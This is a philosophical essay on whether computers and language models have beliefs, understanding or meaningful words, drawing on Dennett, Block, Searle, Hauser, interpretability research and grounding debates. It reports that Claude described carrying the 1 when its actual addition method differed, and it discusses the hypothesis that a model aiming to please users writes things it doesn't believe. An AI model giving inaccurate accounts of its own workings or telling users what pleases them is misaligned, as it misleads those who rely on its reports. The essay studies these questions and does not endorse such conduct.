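Dennett thought that Searle was looking for something extra that isn't there. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) imagines someone playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. The player could take the physical stance and work out how energy will pass through the circuits, which is possible in principle, but nobody could finish the calculation. From the design stance, the player ignores the physics and follows the program's instructions, assuming that nothing breaks. By 1971 the best chess programs were already too complex for even their designers to do this. So the player looks for the program's best move and expects it to play that, as one would with a human opponent. The player treats the program as having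 the goal of winning and information about the position. If taking a knight would later lead to losing a rook, the program will probably leave the knight alone. Dennett calls this the intentional stance.

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) sets out the general procedure. The predictor treats the thing as a rational agent and works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose. These beliefs will mostly be whatever is true, relevant to its interests and available from its experience. The predictor works out what it ought to want in the same way, then predicts that it will do what best serves those wants if those beliefs are true. Such a prediction can fail even when the machine is working properly, because its program may have a weakness that a rational agent wouldn't have. People accept this risk because predicting this way takes so much less work.

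The same is true of the model that explained the map of Greenland. Nobody can predict its answers by multiplying billions of weights by hand. But someone who assumes that it knows how the Mercator projection works and aims to answer correctly can predict what it will say about an island they have just thought of.

In 1971 Dennett did not claim that chess computers really had beliefs. He wrote that whatever they had could be called beliefs, "belief-analogues" or "Intentional whatnots" without changing the predictions. (Chalmers's recent term "quasi-belief" similarly leaves open whether the belief is real.) By 1981, however, he held that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and extensively is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". This is a form of interpretivism, the view that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways best made sense of by attributing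 them. For Dennett, whether something has beliefs is still an objective matter, because the predictions either succeed or fail. The way to find out is to test those predictions, and it may be a mistake to look inside the system for the beliefs themselves.

### Are beliefs a useful fiction?

A method can predict well even if it assumes something false. Sailors have navigated successfully by treating the stars as points on a sphere that turns around the Earth. Perhaps the chess program likewise has no beliefs, even though treating it as if it did predicts its moves.

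In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) replies that beliefs are more like centres of gravity. A chair's centre of gravity is a mathematical point that nobody would find by cutting the chair open, yet it belongs in a good description of the forces on the chair. He contrasts it with the centre of the smallest sphere that contains every sock he has ever lost, which is equally well defined but of no use to anyone.

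To say more exactly when a pattern is real, Dennett prints six pictures, each made of ten rows of ninety dots. A program produced them all by printing ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, then adding different amounts of random error. Copying out a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. A nearly clean picture can be described in fewer bits by giving the rule and listing the exceptions. If nine dots are wrong, and it takes ten bits to say where each one is, the list takes only 90 bits. In the noisiest picture, there are so many exceptions that using the rule saves nothing, and Dennett says the pattern is no longer there, although the same program made the picture. On his account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than copying it out, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

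Dennett then applies this test to behaviour, using the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off in steps. A cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on at the next step, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and any other cell goes off. Someone could in principle arrange the cells into a computer that plays chess. By one estimate, a self-copying machine with a computer of this kind inside it would take about 10¹³ cells. An observer who knew only the rule could predict everything it did by following trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. An observer who noticed that it was playing chess could predict its next move by looking for a good one. The chess player is a real pattern in the cells, even though the grid contains only cells.

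This is a good answer to the charge of fiction, since a description that reliably saves so much work must capture something real, though it is less clear what. Fodor thought that beliefs would be real only if the brain contained matching structures, which behaviour reveals imperfectly. Dennett answered that the order in behaviour may come from many small causes and need no copy of itself in the brain, just as a bird's wing works by aerodynamic principles without containing a statement of them. He also allowed that two observers might find different patterns in the same data and both make money betting on them, and that nothing would settle which was right. Two people might then disagree about what a machine believes without either having missed a fact. Many philosophers could accept this about a machine's beliefs but not about their own.

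### American quarters in Panama

Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, argues that people are no different from machines in this respect. His example is an American drinks machine that enters a certain state when someone inserts a quarter. We might say that the state means "quarter here", and that the machine makes a mistake when a metal slug of the right size puts it in that state. Suppose a drinks company in Panama then chooses the machine to accept quarter-balboas, which American mints struck from the same stock as quarters between 1966 and 1984. Although nothing inside the machine has changed, the state now means "quarter-balboa here", and an American quarter counts as a slug.

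Searle and Fodor could agree with all of this, because they thought such a machine had only derived intentionality. But they held that when a person thinks she sees a horse, her thought has intrinsic intentionality.

Dennett asks readers to imagine that they want to live in the twenty-fifth century and must hibernate in a capsule until 2401. They can't rely on their descendants to look after the capsule, so they build a robot to carry it, find energy and avoid danger. Since its owner will be unconscious, the robot has to make its own plans and deal with other robots, one of which might persuade it to abandon its owner. On Searle's view, the robot would still only act as if it planned and decided, because its intentionality would derive from the purpose for which someone built it. But the biologist Richard Dawkins describes people as survival machines too, which natural selection designed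 to preserve genes. Dennett concludes that if the robot's intentionality is derived, ours is too.

Dennett admits that the comparison isn't exact. An engineer can give a machine's state a meaning she has in mind, whereas natural selection has no foresight and represents nothing. Dennett also accepts that where our evolutionary purposes are unclear, there is no deeper fact about what our thoughts mean. A defender of Searle can avoid this conclusion by saying that a thought's meaning doesn't depend on why evolution produced brains. But then the meaning of a robot's states doesn't depend on why people built it either. The story defeats one common reason for denying intrinsic intentionality to machines, which is that people made them to serve a purpose, but it doesn't show that human thoughts lack it.

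The philosopher Fred Dretske took a position in between, telling Dennett that an artefact could not have original intentionality when it was made but might acquire it through learning. Fodor objected that this required a sharp line between the period when a state is still acquiring its meaning and the later period when it can be mistaken, and he wondered whether anything marks that line. This is a serious problem for animals, but a language model does have something like a marker, because its developers stop training it and fix its weights.

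### A table of every conversation

If Dennett is right, it shouldn't matter how a system produces its behaviour, as long as the behaviour fits the pattern. Block argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that it does matter. He imagines something like Turing's recorded sonnet on a far larger scale.

Block first improves on Turing's game, because human judges are too easy to fool. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a simple program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. Block therefore considers a definition that doesn't mention judges, in which conversational intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to anything anyone might say. He then describes a machine that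 has this capacity but no intelligence.

A large team of programmers lists every conversation that people could type in an hour, provided that one side's remarks are all sensible. The list is finite because English has a finite number of words and people can type only so many in an hour. To keep the answers consistent, the programmers might write the ones Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When a user types sentence A, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the user replies with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. The machine works like the program LOOK-UP, with its table of falling times, except that the machine's table covers anything a user could type in an hour.

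Block thinks that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. He compares it with a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves in the game against the other. Jones seems to be a genius, but nobody who knew his method would take the moves as a sign of his intelligence. So whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. Block rules out only one way of producing sensible answers. He doesn't conclude that a machine has to think the way people do, and he would count Martians with very different mental processes as intelligent.

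*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. One obvious defect in that behaviour is that a table written last year can't discuss this morning's news, but Block points out that an intelligent castaway couldn't either. To find a more damaging defect, a critic would need a remark that the machine answers senselessly, but the programmers have supposedly prepared a sensible answer to every remark that fits into the hour.

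Nobody could build the machine. Block cites an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations. Even if the programmers stored just one reply to each thing the user might say, and the user contributed 50 of the 100 sentences, there would still be 10⁷⁵⁰ branches, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

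Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition. If intelligence meant the ability to respond sensibly, an unintelligent machine that responded sensibly would be a contradiction, like a married bachelor. The table is absurdly large, but it is not contradictory. Block's reply seems right, and the machine is a problem for Dennett too, because anyone who treated it as Aunt Bertha, with her beliefs and wishes, could reliably predict a great many of its answers.

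Most people who are impressed by a machine's conversation treat it as evidence of intelligence, not as the definition of it, so the size of the lookup table matters a great deal. No physical machine can get through an hour of unrestricted conversation by looking up every reply, so a machine that succeeds must use a much more compact method. A language model with a few hundred billion weights can't store 10⁷⁵⁰ branches, so it must exploit regularities in language or in the world. We can't infer from this which regularities it exploits, or whether exploiting them amounts to understanding. Short conversations are much weaker evidence. Block suggests that a smaller table with some of Weizenbaum's tricks might do as well as an ordinary person who is bored and not really listening.

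Someone could defend the definition by adding that the system must respond sensibly without using an impossibly large table. Block answers that this concedes his point, because it is a condition on how the system works inside. He also describes a computer that needs no table because it calculates the movements of every particle in your body and types whatever you would have typed. He says it would only be mimicking your philosophy, not doing philosophy. This example is less convincing than the table, since the calculation would have to track everything that happens in your brain while you think.

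### Looking for beliefs and desires in language models

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They look for both internal representations and dispositions to act, because nearly every theory explains these states by some combination of the two.

They argue that language models have representations because the models meet every one of a set of conditions drawn from several theories. States inside the models carry information about the world, affect what the models write and support reasoning. Some of these states have a structure that matches what they represent, and they arose through training, which selects for useful states somewhat as evolution does. One of their examples is a network trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A separate program, given only the network's internal activity, identified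 whether each square was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. But that program might itself have computed the board position from traces of the moves. In an earlier version of the paper, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) explain how to check this. Researchers alter the activity that seems to stand for one square and see whether the network's output changes accordingly. If it does, the network was using that activity to keep track of the board.

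Even if a model has representations, an interpretivist still has to look at what it does to decide whether it has desires. It might behave too erratically for any set of goals to explain. Goldstein and Levinstein consider the objection that a language model can't do much because it only produces text. They reply that a person who could act only by writing could still have beliefs and desires, and that some models now control robot arms. They also describe an experiment with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or refuses. An early ChatGPT model tended to make higher offers if it had previously played the receiving role, though GPT-4's offers did not change. The change in the early model's offers suggests some grasp of the other player's position, but the earlier text might also have made generous offers more likely without any plan.

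Coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs, provide better evidence. They divide a task into parts, write code, test it and change the plan when a test fails. It is natural to say that such an agent believes the fault is in a certain file and wants the tests to pass. Goldstein and Levinstein give several reasons for caution. One is that the agent gets its goals from the user, but this seems minor, since an employee can want to finish a job that someone else assigned. Another is that it starts each session with no memory of earlier ones, but stored notes can partly make up for this, and even a person with severe amnesia has beliefs. A more serious problem is that pretraining, later training, and instructions from both the developer and the user all influence what the agent does, so its apparent goals may be a patchwork.

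Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can make a model behave very differently, which is hard to reconcile with a steady pursuit of goals. They suggest that each conversation might produce a separate agent, such as one that wants to win at chess or one that wants to write a good poem. Alternatively, a single lasting goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the variation, and the model might sometimes write things it doesn't believe. This second suggestion needs independent support, because any inconsistency could be explained away as a lie. They propose giving a model the same game under many different prompts to see whether its strategy stays the same.

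They conclude that language models represent the world, but leave open whether the models have the stable dispositions that beliefs and desires require. They expect progress to be easier for those who, like Fodor, identify beliefs with internal states that play the right role, because researchers can inspect everything inside a model.

### Does interpretivism find believers everywhere?

Dennett's own examples suggest that interpretivism counts too many things as thinkers. In *True Believers*, he says that the intentional stance works on thermostats, on clams that keep their shells shut until they are convinced that danger has passed, and on apple trees that are cautious about concluding that spring has come. An electrician explaining how to protect a water pump told him that lightning wants to find the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking another. If successful prediction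 is enough for belief, it is hard to see why lightning doesn't have beliefs, and Searle's complaint that minds would be everywhere seems justified.

An interpretivist can reply that attributing beliefs must yield many predictions and achieve something that a simpler description doesn't. "It turns the boiler off at 20 degrees" is as short as any account of what a thermostat believes and wants, and predicts just as much. The electrician's remark yields a few predictions about lightning, but physics yields better ones. By contrast, an opponent who stops treating a chess program as trying to win loses nearly all ability to predict its moves. On this account belief comes in degrees, with thermostats near the bottom, people at the top and clams somewhere in between. Interpretivists can accept this, since even Searle agreed that understanding comes in degrees. The account also doesn't make a machine's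 beliefs depend on how ignorant its observers are, because by the test in *Real Patterns*, the shorter description exists even if some observer is clever enough to do without it.

This reply works for lightning but not for Block's table, because describing the table's answers as Aunt Bertha's saves an enormous amount of work. An interpretivist could insist that the table has beliefs, but few people will accept that. A more plausible view is that the pattern is real but the beliefs behind it belong to the programmers, who did all the thinking in advance. Anyone who says this accepts that the source of the behaviour matters as well as its pattern. No programmer wrote GPT-6 Astra's answers about Greenland. The people who wrote the geography texts in its training data are more plausible holders of the beliefs behind those answers than its programmers are, at least where the answers resemble the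 texts.

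## When does imitating thought amount to thinking?

People who attribute the beliefs behind a model's answers to the writers of its training texts will probably say that the model only mimics understanding. "Mimic" suggests that the understanding isn't real, but imitating something is sometimes a way of doing it. A child mimicking her father's walk is walking, though she can mimic his snoring while awake. "Simulate" is ambiguous in the same way. "Replicate" suggests that the copy is as good as the original, but a copy can match the original in one respect and differ in another, as when a replica of an old clock has the right face but no mechanism.

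### Storms and sums

Searle's examples of simulation were mostly physical. He mentioned the simulated storm that makes nobody wet. He also compared thought with lactation and photosynthesis, and nobody expects to get milk or sugar by simulating those.

A pocket calculator that simulates a person doing a sum is different, because it also does the sum. When a user types in 36 + 59, it produces the actual answer, 95, and not a description of one. A chess program likewise makes real moves. Making milk requires producing a certain substance, whereas adding only requires getting from two numbers to a third in the right way. If an activity consists entirely of transforming information, a good enough simulation of it is another instance of it.

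The answer does have to come about in the right way. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) describes Clever Hans, a horse in the 1900s who seemed to solve arithmetic problems but was responding to subtle cues that his owner gave unknowingly. Hans gave correct answers but did no arithmetic, because his answers depended on the cues and not on the numbers. A calculator's answers do depend on the numbers, and its procedure works equally well for sums nobody has typed in before.

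Some understanding resembles addition, in that simulating it amounts to doing it. If a model works out that an island's area on a map will shrink to a quarter when the island is moved to the equator, it has drawn the inference, and it is hard to see what a merely simulated inference would be. But understanding may also require something more like milk, which a simulation can't produce, such as conscious experience or the unidentified causal powers that Searle attributed to brains. In that case a program could draw all the right inferences and still lack understanding. The storm example illustrates Searle's view well but is a poor argument for it, because it persuades only people who already think the brain produces understanding physically, just as the calculator example persuades only those who already think understanding is a way of processing information. For reasoning, at least, the calculator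 seems the better comparison.

### Does a pocket calculator think?

Hauser (1993), in *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing*, calls his calculator Cal and offers a short argument:

1. Calculating is thinking.
2. Cal calculates.
3. Therefore, Cal thinks.

Most people reject the conclusion, but both premises look obvious. Mental arithmetic is a standard example of thinking, and we say without hesitation that calculators add and multiply. The natural objection is that "calculates" has a different meaning when applied to Cal than when applied to people. Hauser asks what the difference could be, and insists that critics apply any requirement they propose to people as well as to machines.

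One suggestion is that real calculation has to be conscious. Hauser replies, much as Turing did to Jefferson, that by this standard we should doubt that other people calculate. His reply shows that we don't use consciousness as a test for calculation, but calculation might still depend on it. Another suggestion is that Cal lacks free will and only does what we tell it. Hauser answers that a critic would have to show that some human acts are free in a way no computer's could be, without relying on people's feeling of freedom.

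Dretske suggested that a computer's symbols lack the right causal connections. My word "dog" is about dogs partly because seeing a dog can lead me to use it, whereas a computer may have stored the word without ever encountering a dog. Hauser points out that this account works poorly for arithmetic, because nobody can see or touch a number. Perhaps a system must be able to count something before its numerals can stand for numbers, but Cal can count key presses.

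A critic might also say that something that can do only arithmetic isn't a thinker. Hauser imagines programming his laptop, Sparky, to follow the same procedure as Cal. It would be odd to say that Sparky calculates and Cal doesn't, just because Sparky could also run other programs.

For Hauser, it is enough that a person could follow Cal's procedure by hand and would be calculating in doing so, even if people normally use a different procedure. Searle could object that someone who followed Cal's rules with unfamiliar symbols wouldn't know they were adding, just as the man in the Chinese room doesn't know he is answering questions. But we could still say that this person had worked out the sum without knowing it, while it is harder to say that someone had understood a story without knowing it. Calculating seems to require less of whoever does it than understanding does.

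Hauser claims only that Cal thinks in the ordinary, generic sense of having at least one kind of mental state with content, not that Cal is a conscious or unified self. William Rapaport replied that calculators think in a weak, unexciting sense but not in a stronger one, which seems right. Hauser makes a good case that simulated calculation is calculation, but someone who asks whether GPT-6 Astra understands map projections is asking whether it has much more than Cal does.

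### Three levels of description

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed a way to say more exactly what a copy shares with its original. As Keller and Eisenmann explain, Marr held that a full account of an information-processing system must cover three levels. The computational level is the problem the system solves and why it solves it. The algorithmic level is the procedure it uses, including how it represents the problem. The implementational level is the physical machinery that carries out the procedure.

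A schoolchild and a calculator solve the same problem when they add 36 and 59, but the child uses neurons and the calculator uses electronic circuits. So "the calculator replicates human addition" is true at the level of the problem and false at the level of the machinery. Whether it is true at the level of the procedure depends on how someone designed the calculator, and we would have to look inside to find out.

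People who disagree about whether a machine thinks may be considering different levels. Behaviourists consider only the first, functionalists also consider the second, and identity theorists consider the third.

Language models are unusual because engineers know a lot about them but can predict little of what they do. Keller and Eisenmann point out that engineers understand the chips, wrote the software that does the multiplications, and chose the training objective. But training sets billions of weights automatically, and nobody can tell from those weights how a model solves a particular problem. Knowing every multiplication is rather like knowing when every neuron in a child's brain fires, which doesn't tell us whether the child adds by carrying the 1.

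### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company released in October 2024, adds numbers. They built an approximate version of the model out of 30 million "features", units that often respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number that ends in 9. They traced which features affected which others on the way to an answer. To find out what the arithmetic features responded to, they gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

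When the model adds 36 and 59, it follows two routes at the same time. On one route, features for numbers of roughly the right size lead to a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which leads to one for a sum near 92. The other route uses only the last digits. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 lead to a feature that works like an entry in a memorised table, which leads to one for sums ending in 5. The model then combines the results and answers 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

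The researchers also asked Claude, "What is 36+59?", and then how it got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 95. This is the method taught in schools, but the researchers found the same two routes as before and no sign of carrying. They explain that the model learned to describe addition from the many explanations in its training text, but learned to add as training adjusted its weights to get sums right. Nothing ensured that its explanations would match the procedure it learned.

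"Claude replicates human addition" is therefore true at the level of the problem, at least for this sum, partly true at the level of the procedure, and false at the level of the machinery. Like many people, Claude has memorised the sums of one-digit numbers, but it combines them with a rough estimate instead of carrying. By Hauser's standard this is still real addition, because a person who thought "about 92, and it ends in 5" would be adding. Claude's explanation is more like the child's imitation snoring, because it is presented as a report of how Claude got the answer but describes a method Claude didn't use.

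Claude probably didn't remember "36 + 59 = 95" from its training text, because it used the same piece of arithmetic in texts that don't set out a sum. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict when an observation would end. The observation began at minute 6, and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The feature was active again when the model predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model predicted 1998.

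Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of what the model was doing. Other models may add differently. But the example shows that a model's explanation can be correct about the subject while misdescribing how the model reached its answer. This doesn't count against its ability to add, since people can recognise a face without being able to say how. But when a model explains why Greenland shrinks, we learn something about maps and very little about how the model arrived at its answer. The chains of thought that reasoning models write raise the same problem on a larger scale.

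### "It only predicts the next word"

Many critics think they can answer this question without examining a model's inner workings. They argue that a language model is trained to predict text, so it can only imitate the people who wrote that text. Grzankowski and colleagues call this kind of argument the etiological strategy, because it uses the causes of a model's behaviour to undermine the case for crediting it with a mind. Those causes may be how developers trained the model or how it computes each output, as when critics say it only multiplies matrices.

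Some critics argue that we don't need to mention reasoning because we can explain the output without it. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this works only if the two explanations compete, and often they don't. Thirst and nerve signals both explain why someone reaches for a glass, and most people accept both explanations. Similarly, predicting what follows "2 + 2 =" is also an arithmetic task, and predicting what follows "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is also a logic task. "Predicting the next token" covers an enormous number of tasks, and reasoning may be the best way to do some of them.

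Even where the explanations do compete, the critic's is simpler but not necessarily better, because it would fit any output. "It predicts the next token" explains a wrong answer as easily as a right one, so we can't use it to forecast which the model will give. "It has learned to add two-digit numbers" implies that the model will get new sums right, which we can test. Grzankowski and colleagues compare the critic's explanation to saying that human behaviour is matter in motion, which is true but doesn't predict what people will do.

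The strategy works better when the critic can point to something specific in the training data. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that it has some force against a model's reports of conscious experience. The training text is full of people describing their experiences, which plausibly explains why a model produces such descriptions whether or not it has any experiences. Similarly, the training text contains many explanations like Claude's account of carrying the 1, so Claude could have produced that account without observing its own workings, and the evidence from inside the model suggests that it did. Its use of the same feature for sums, observation times and journal dates is much harder to explain as copying. Critics therefore have to make the argument from training separately for each ability.

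Some critics argue that a system with the wrong history can't understand, however good its output. Emily Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that a language model produces text without any model of the reader's mind, because its training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener". Grzankowski and colleagues answer that a network might learn to represent what writers and readers think because this helps it predict what they write. Training on human feedback also encourages it to track what people want. They add that nobody yet knows which histories understanding requires. They are right that Bender's conclusion doesn't follow from what the training data lacked, but their argument shows only that a network might learn to represent its readers. Finding out which models do so requires evidence about those particular models.

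### The comparison with evolution

In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) joke that if language models are "just next-token predictors", then people are "just next-child producers", because evolution shaped us only by favouring whatever left more descendants. But people write poetry and do geometry, so a simple objective can produce a complicated system with abilities that aren't part of the objective.

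Hussain and colleagues concede that evolution and training differ. Our ancestors lived in a world that was probably richer than a collection of online text, and they had complex nervous systems and competed for resources. These differences may have made evolution more likely than training to produce thought. But Hussain and colleagues argue that training could still produce it by another route. People write with purposes, so a network that models those purposes should predict their writing better. They also mention theories that the human brain is itself largely a prediction device. Anyone who thinks prediction is too simple an objective to produce thought would have to reject these theories or conclude that people don't think either.

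A better answer for the deflationist than the richer environment is that evolution and pretraining reward different things. Thinking presumably helped our ancestors find food, avoid predators and raise children, and evolution rewarded them for doing those things rather than for resembling thinkers. Pretraining rewards a network for producing text like the text that thinkers wrote. We should therefore expect the network to resemble a thinker whether it has learned to think or has found some simpler way to produce the same words. This makes the resemblance weaker evidence of thinking than it would be in an animal.

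In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. They observe that people who talk to ELIZA, Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, soon lose the impression that they are talking to someone, whereas people who talk to language models keep it. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) reply in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that models can become less accurate in long conversations. They add that even a model that stayed consistent might only be better at producing the ELIZA effect, the tendency to see more understanding in a program than its workings justify.

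This is a good reason not to rely on impressions, but it applies less well to abilities that developers train in other ways. Hussain and colleagues note that in some later stages of training, a program rewards the model according to fixed rules, for instance when its answer to a problem is correct. To get such a reward, the model has to be right, not just sound like a person who is right. When they were writing in 2025, pretraining still used most of the data and computing power, but developers were no longer training these models only to predict text.

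Hussain and colleagues also discuss people who say that a language model is "just a machine". If thinking is defined as something only humans do, then machines can't think, but only because of that definition. Biologists once reserved self-awareness and emotion for humans too, and learned more about animals when they stopped. Hussain and colleagues don't claim to have shown that models think. They also exempt from this criticism people such as Searle, who say what they believe machines lack.

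### Clocks and tide tables

In *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, the cognitive scientists Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest explain what is wrong with inferring human-like thought from human-like output. They worry about psychologists who want to experiment on language models instead of people. People could predict the tides long before they knew that the Moon causes them. Sailors still use tables that give the water level for each date and time, but these tables don't explain the tides. A model that predicts what people will say may likewise do nothing to explain why they say it.

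Van Rooij and Guest also reject the inference that a model works like a brain because activity in the two is similar. A digital clock and an analogue clock both tell the time, and a researcher could find correlations between their parts, but they work in completely different ways. Claude's addition supports their point. Anyone who inferred from its correct answers that it carried the 1 would have been wrong, and asking Claude how it got the answers would have made them more confident.

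But both clocks really do tell the time. If understanding is like telling the time, a machine could understand something without working the way we do. Voudouris and colleagues take this possibility seriously because animal researchers have had to. Dogs do badly on a test in which an experimenter puts a treat in a container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the treat there and shows the dog the empty container. Early researchers concluded that dogs can't keep track of hidden objects. Later research showed that the container distracted them, and other tests suggest that they do have this ability. The early researchers had wrongly assumed that a dog with the ability would perform like a human. The clock example supports a conclusion only about procedures, so we need a further argument to show that a system with a different procedure isn't thinking.

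Van Rooij and Guest have a further argument. They call AI systems "decoys", which may look like minds but can't be, because training a system to have human-level cognition would take an impossible amount of computation. Radboud University, where both work, quotes the conclusion that AI "can never meaningfully replicate human cognition". The argument depends on a theorem in an earlier paper, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues' *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, which concerns an idealised engineer who has examples of situations and of what people did in them. The engineer has to find a program, no longer than a given limit, that responds appropriately at least slightly more often than chance:

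Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here A(s) is the program's response to situation s, Bₛ is the set of appropriate responses to s, and B is the set of all possible responses. A program that picked responses at random would succeed with probability |Bₛ|/|B|. Program A has to beat this by a margin of ε(n), where n measures the complexity of the situations. The margin may shrink as n grows, but not too quickly.

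To prove that no practical method can find such a program, van Rooij and colleagues relate the task to a problem that computer scientists consider intractable. In that problem, someone receives data and must say whether a short, efficient program fits it perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. They are promised that one of the two is true. If the engineer had a fast method, this person could run it on the data and check whether the resulting program beat chance. That would solve the intractable problem, so no such method can exist.

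Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, identifies a gap in this proof. The proof covers only methods that must work on any data a computer can generate efficiently, including data scrambled with a cryptographic function. An engineer needs only a method that works on human behaviour, which is far from arbitrary. Human chess moves, for instance, mostly follow the rules of chess. Guerzhoy points out that the same proof would show that no system could learn to sort the photographs in the ImageNet collection into categories, which neural networks have long done, or even to tell dark pictures from light ones. A system's design can also suit it to a certain kind of data, as some networks are suited to images.

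Guerzhoy's objection succeeds against the proof, though he doesn't claim to have shown that a system can learn human cognition from data. Van Rooij and Guest could try to show that human behaviour is itself too complex to learn, but they would need a mathematical description of it, which nobody has.

Their position also differs from Searle's. They accept that human cognition may be a form of computation, and deny only that anyone could build a copy of it in practice. They therefore give no reason to think a successful copy would merely simulate thought.

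In a footnote, van Rooij and Guest allow that AI systems may "mimic human performance" on well-circumscribed tasks. "Mimic" reasonably describes Claude's account of carrying the 1, but not the solutions that OpenAI's model found to ten open mathematical problems in the summer of 2026. Although the model had learned from human mathematics, as mathematicians do, nobody had solved those problems before, so there was no human performance to mimic.

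## Are a language model's words about anything?

If a user asks Claude for the capital of Spain, it answers, "Madrid is the capital of Spain." Whether this is true depends on the city, so anyone who calls it true assumes that "Madrid" stands for that city. Yet Claude has never been there, and it learned the word from text. The sentence might be about Madrid even if nothing in Claude is. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, use this exchange to separate what the sentence means from whether Claude itself means anything by it.

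Researchers use the word "grounding" for whatever connects a symbol to the thing in the world that it stands for.

### A dictionary and an octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the symbol grounding problem using the example of someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each word they look up is defined in characters they don't know, and looking those up leads only to more characters. They could learn which characters go with which without ever finding out what any of them stands for. Harnad allowed that an adult might eventually manage it, as people have deciphered ancient scripts, by relying on a first language and on experience of the world. Someone who had to learn a first language this way would have nothing to rely on. English dictionaries are circular too, defining "Madrid" as the capital of Spain and "Spain"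 as the country whose capital is Madrid.

Harnad concluded that some words must get their meaning from something other than words. People learn to recognise horses and stripes by sight, for instance, and can then learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes".

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the problem a new form in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate desert islands and message each other by telegraph. A very clever octopus, which has never seen either island, taps the cable. It knows no English but is good at spotting patterns, and after a while it can predict how B will answer A. Then it cuts the cable and answers A itself. A notices nothing while they exchange small talk. One day A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks what B thinks. The octopus has no idea what "rope" or "coconut" stands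 for, but it can send the sort of praise B used to send, and A may be satisfied. Finally a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. The octopus can't work out anything useful, because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

People have written so much about bears that current models give sensible advice about them. So a system can learn from text alone to answer questions that Bender and Koller expected it to get wrong. But they also concluded, more generally, that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning. Good advice about bears doesn't refute this, because the octopus might have picked up the right patterns from a longer conversation over the cable and still had no idea what a bear was.

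Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, replies that text can reveal more about meaning than it explicitly states. In one early system that represented words as vectors, the step from "man" to "woman" was roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen", although nobody had labelled any word as masculine or feminine. But a reader of Harnad's dictionary could learn that a queen isn't a king without having a word that stands for actual queens.

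### Does meaning require an intention?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have meaning only if whoever produces them has the right intentions, and that language models lack these intentions. In their example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes she is talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still call her statement false, because she meant the animal.

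They extend this to all words. Any string of letters could mean anything in some possible language, so something must tie a speaker's words to one language. For example, "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and about footwear in Canadian English. Speakers don't have to think consciously about which language they are using. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment, and it is enough that the animal concept led her to speak.

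On this view, "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is neither true nor false when Claude produces it. "Capital" could mean a seat of government or a sum of money, and Claude intends neither. Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare such output with an ant's trail in the sand that happens to form an English sentence. Readers give the trail an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. They can even learn from a chatbot this way, by choosing the reading that would best answer their question.

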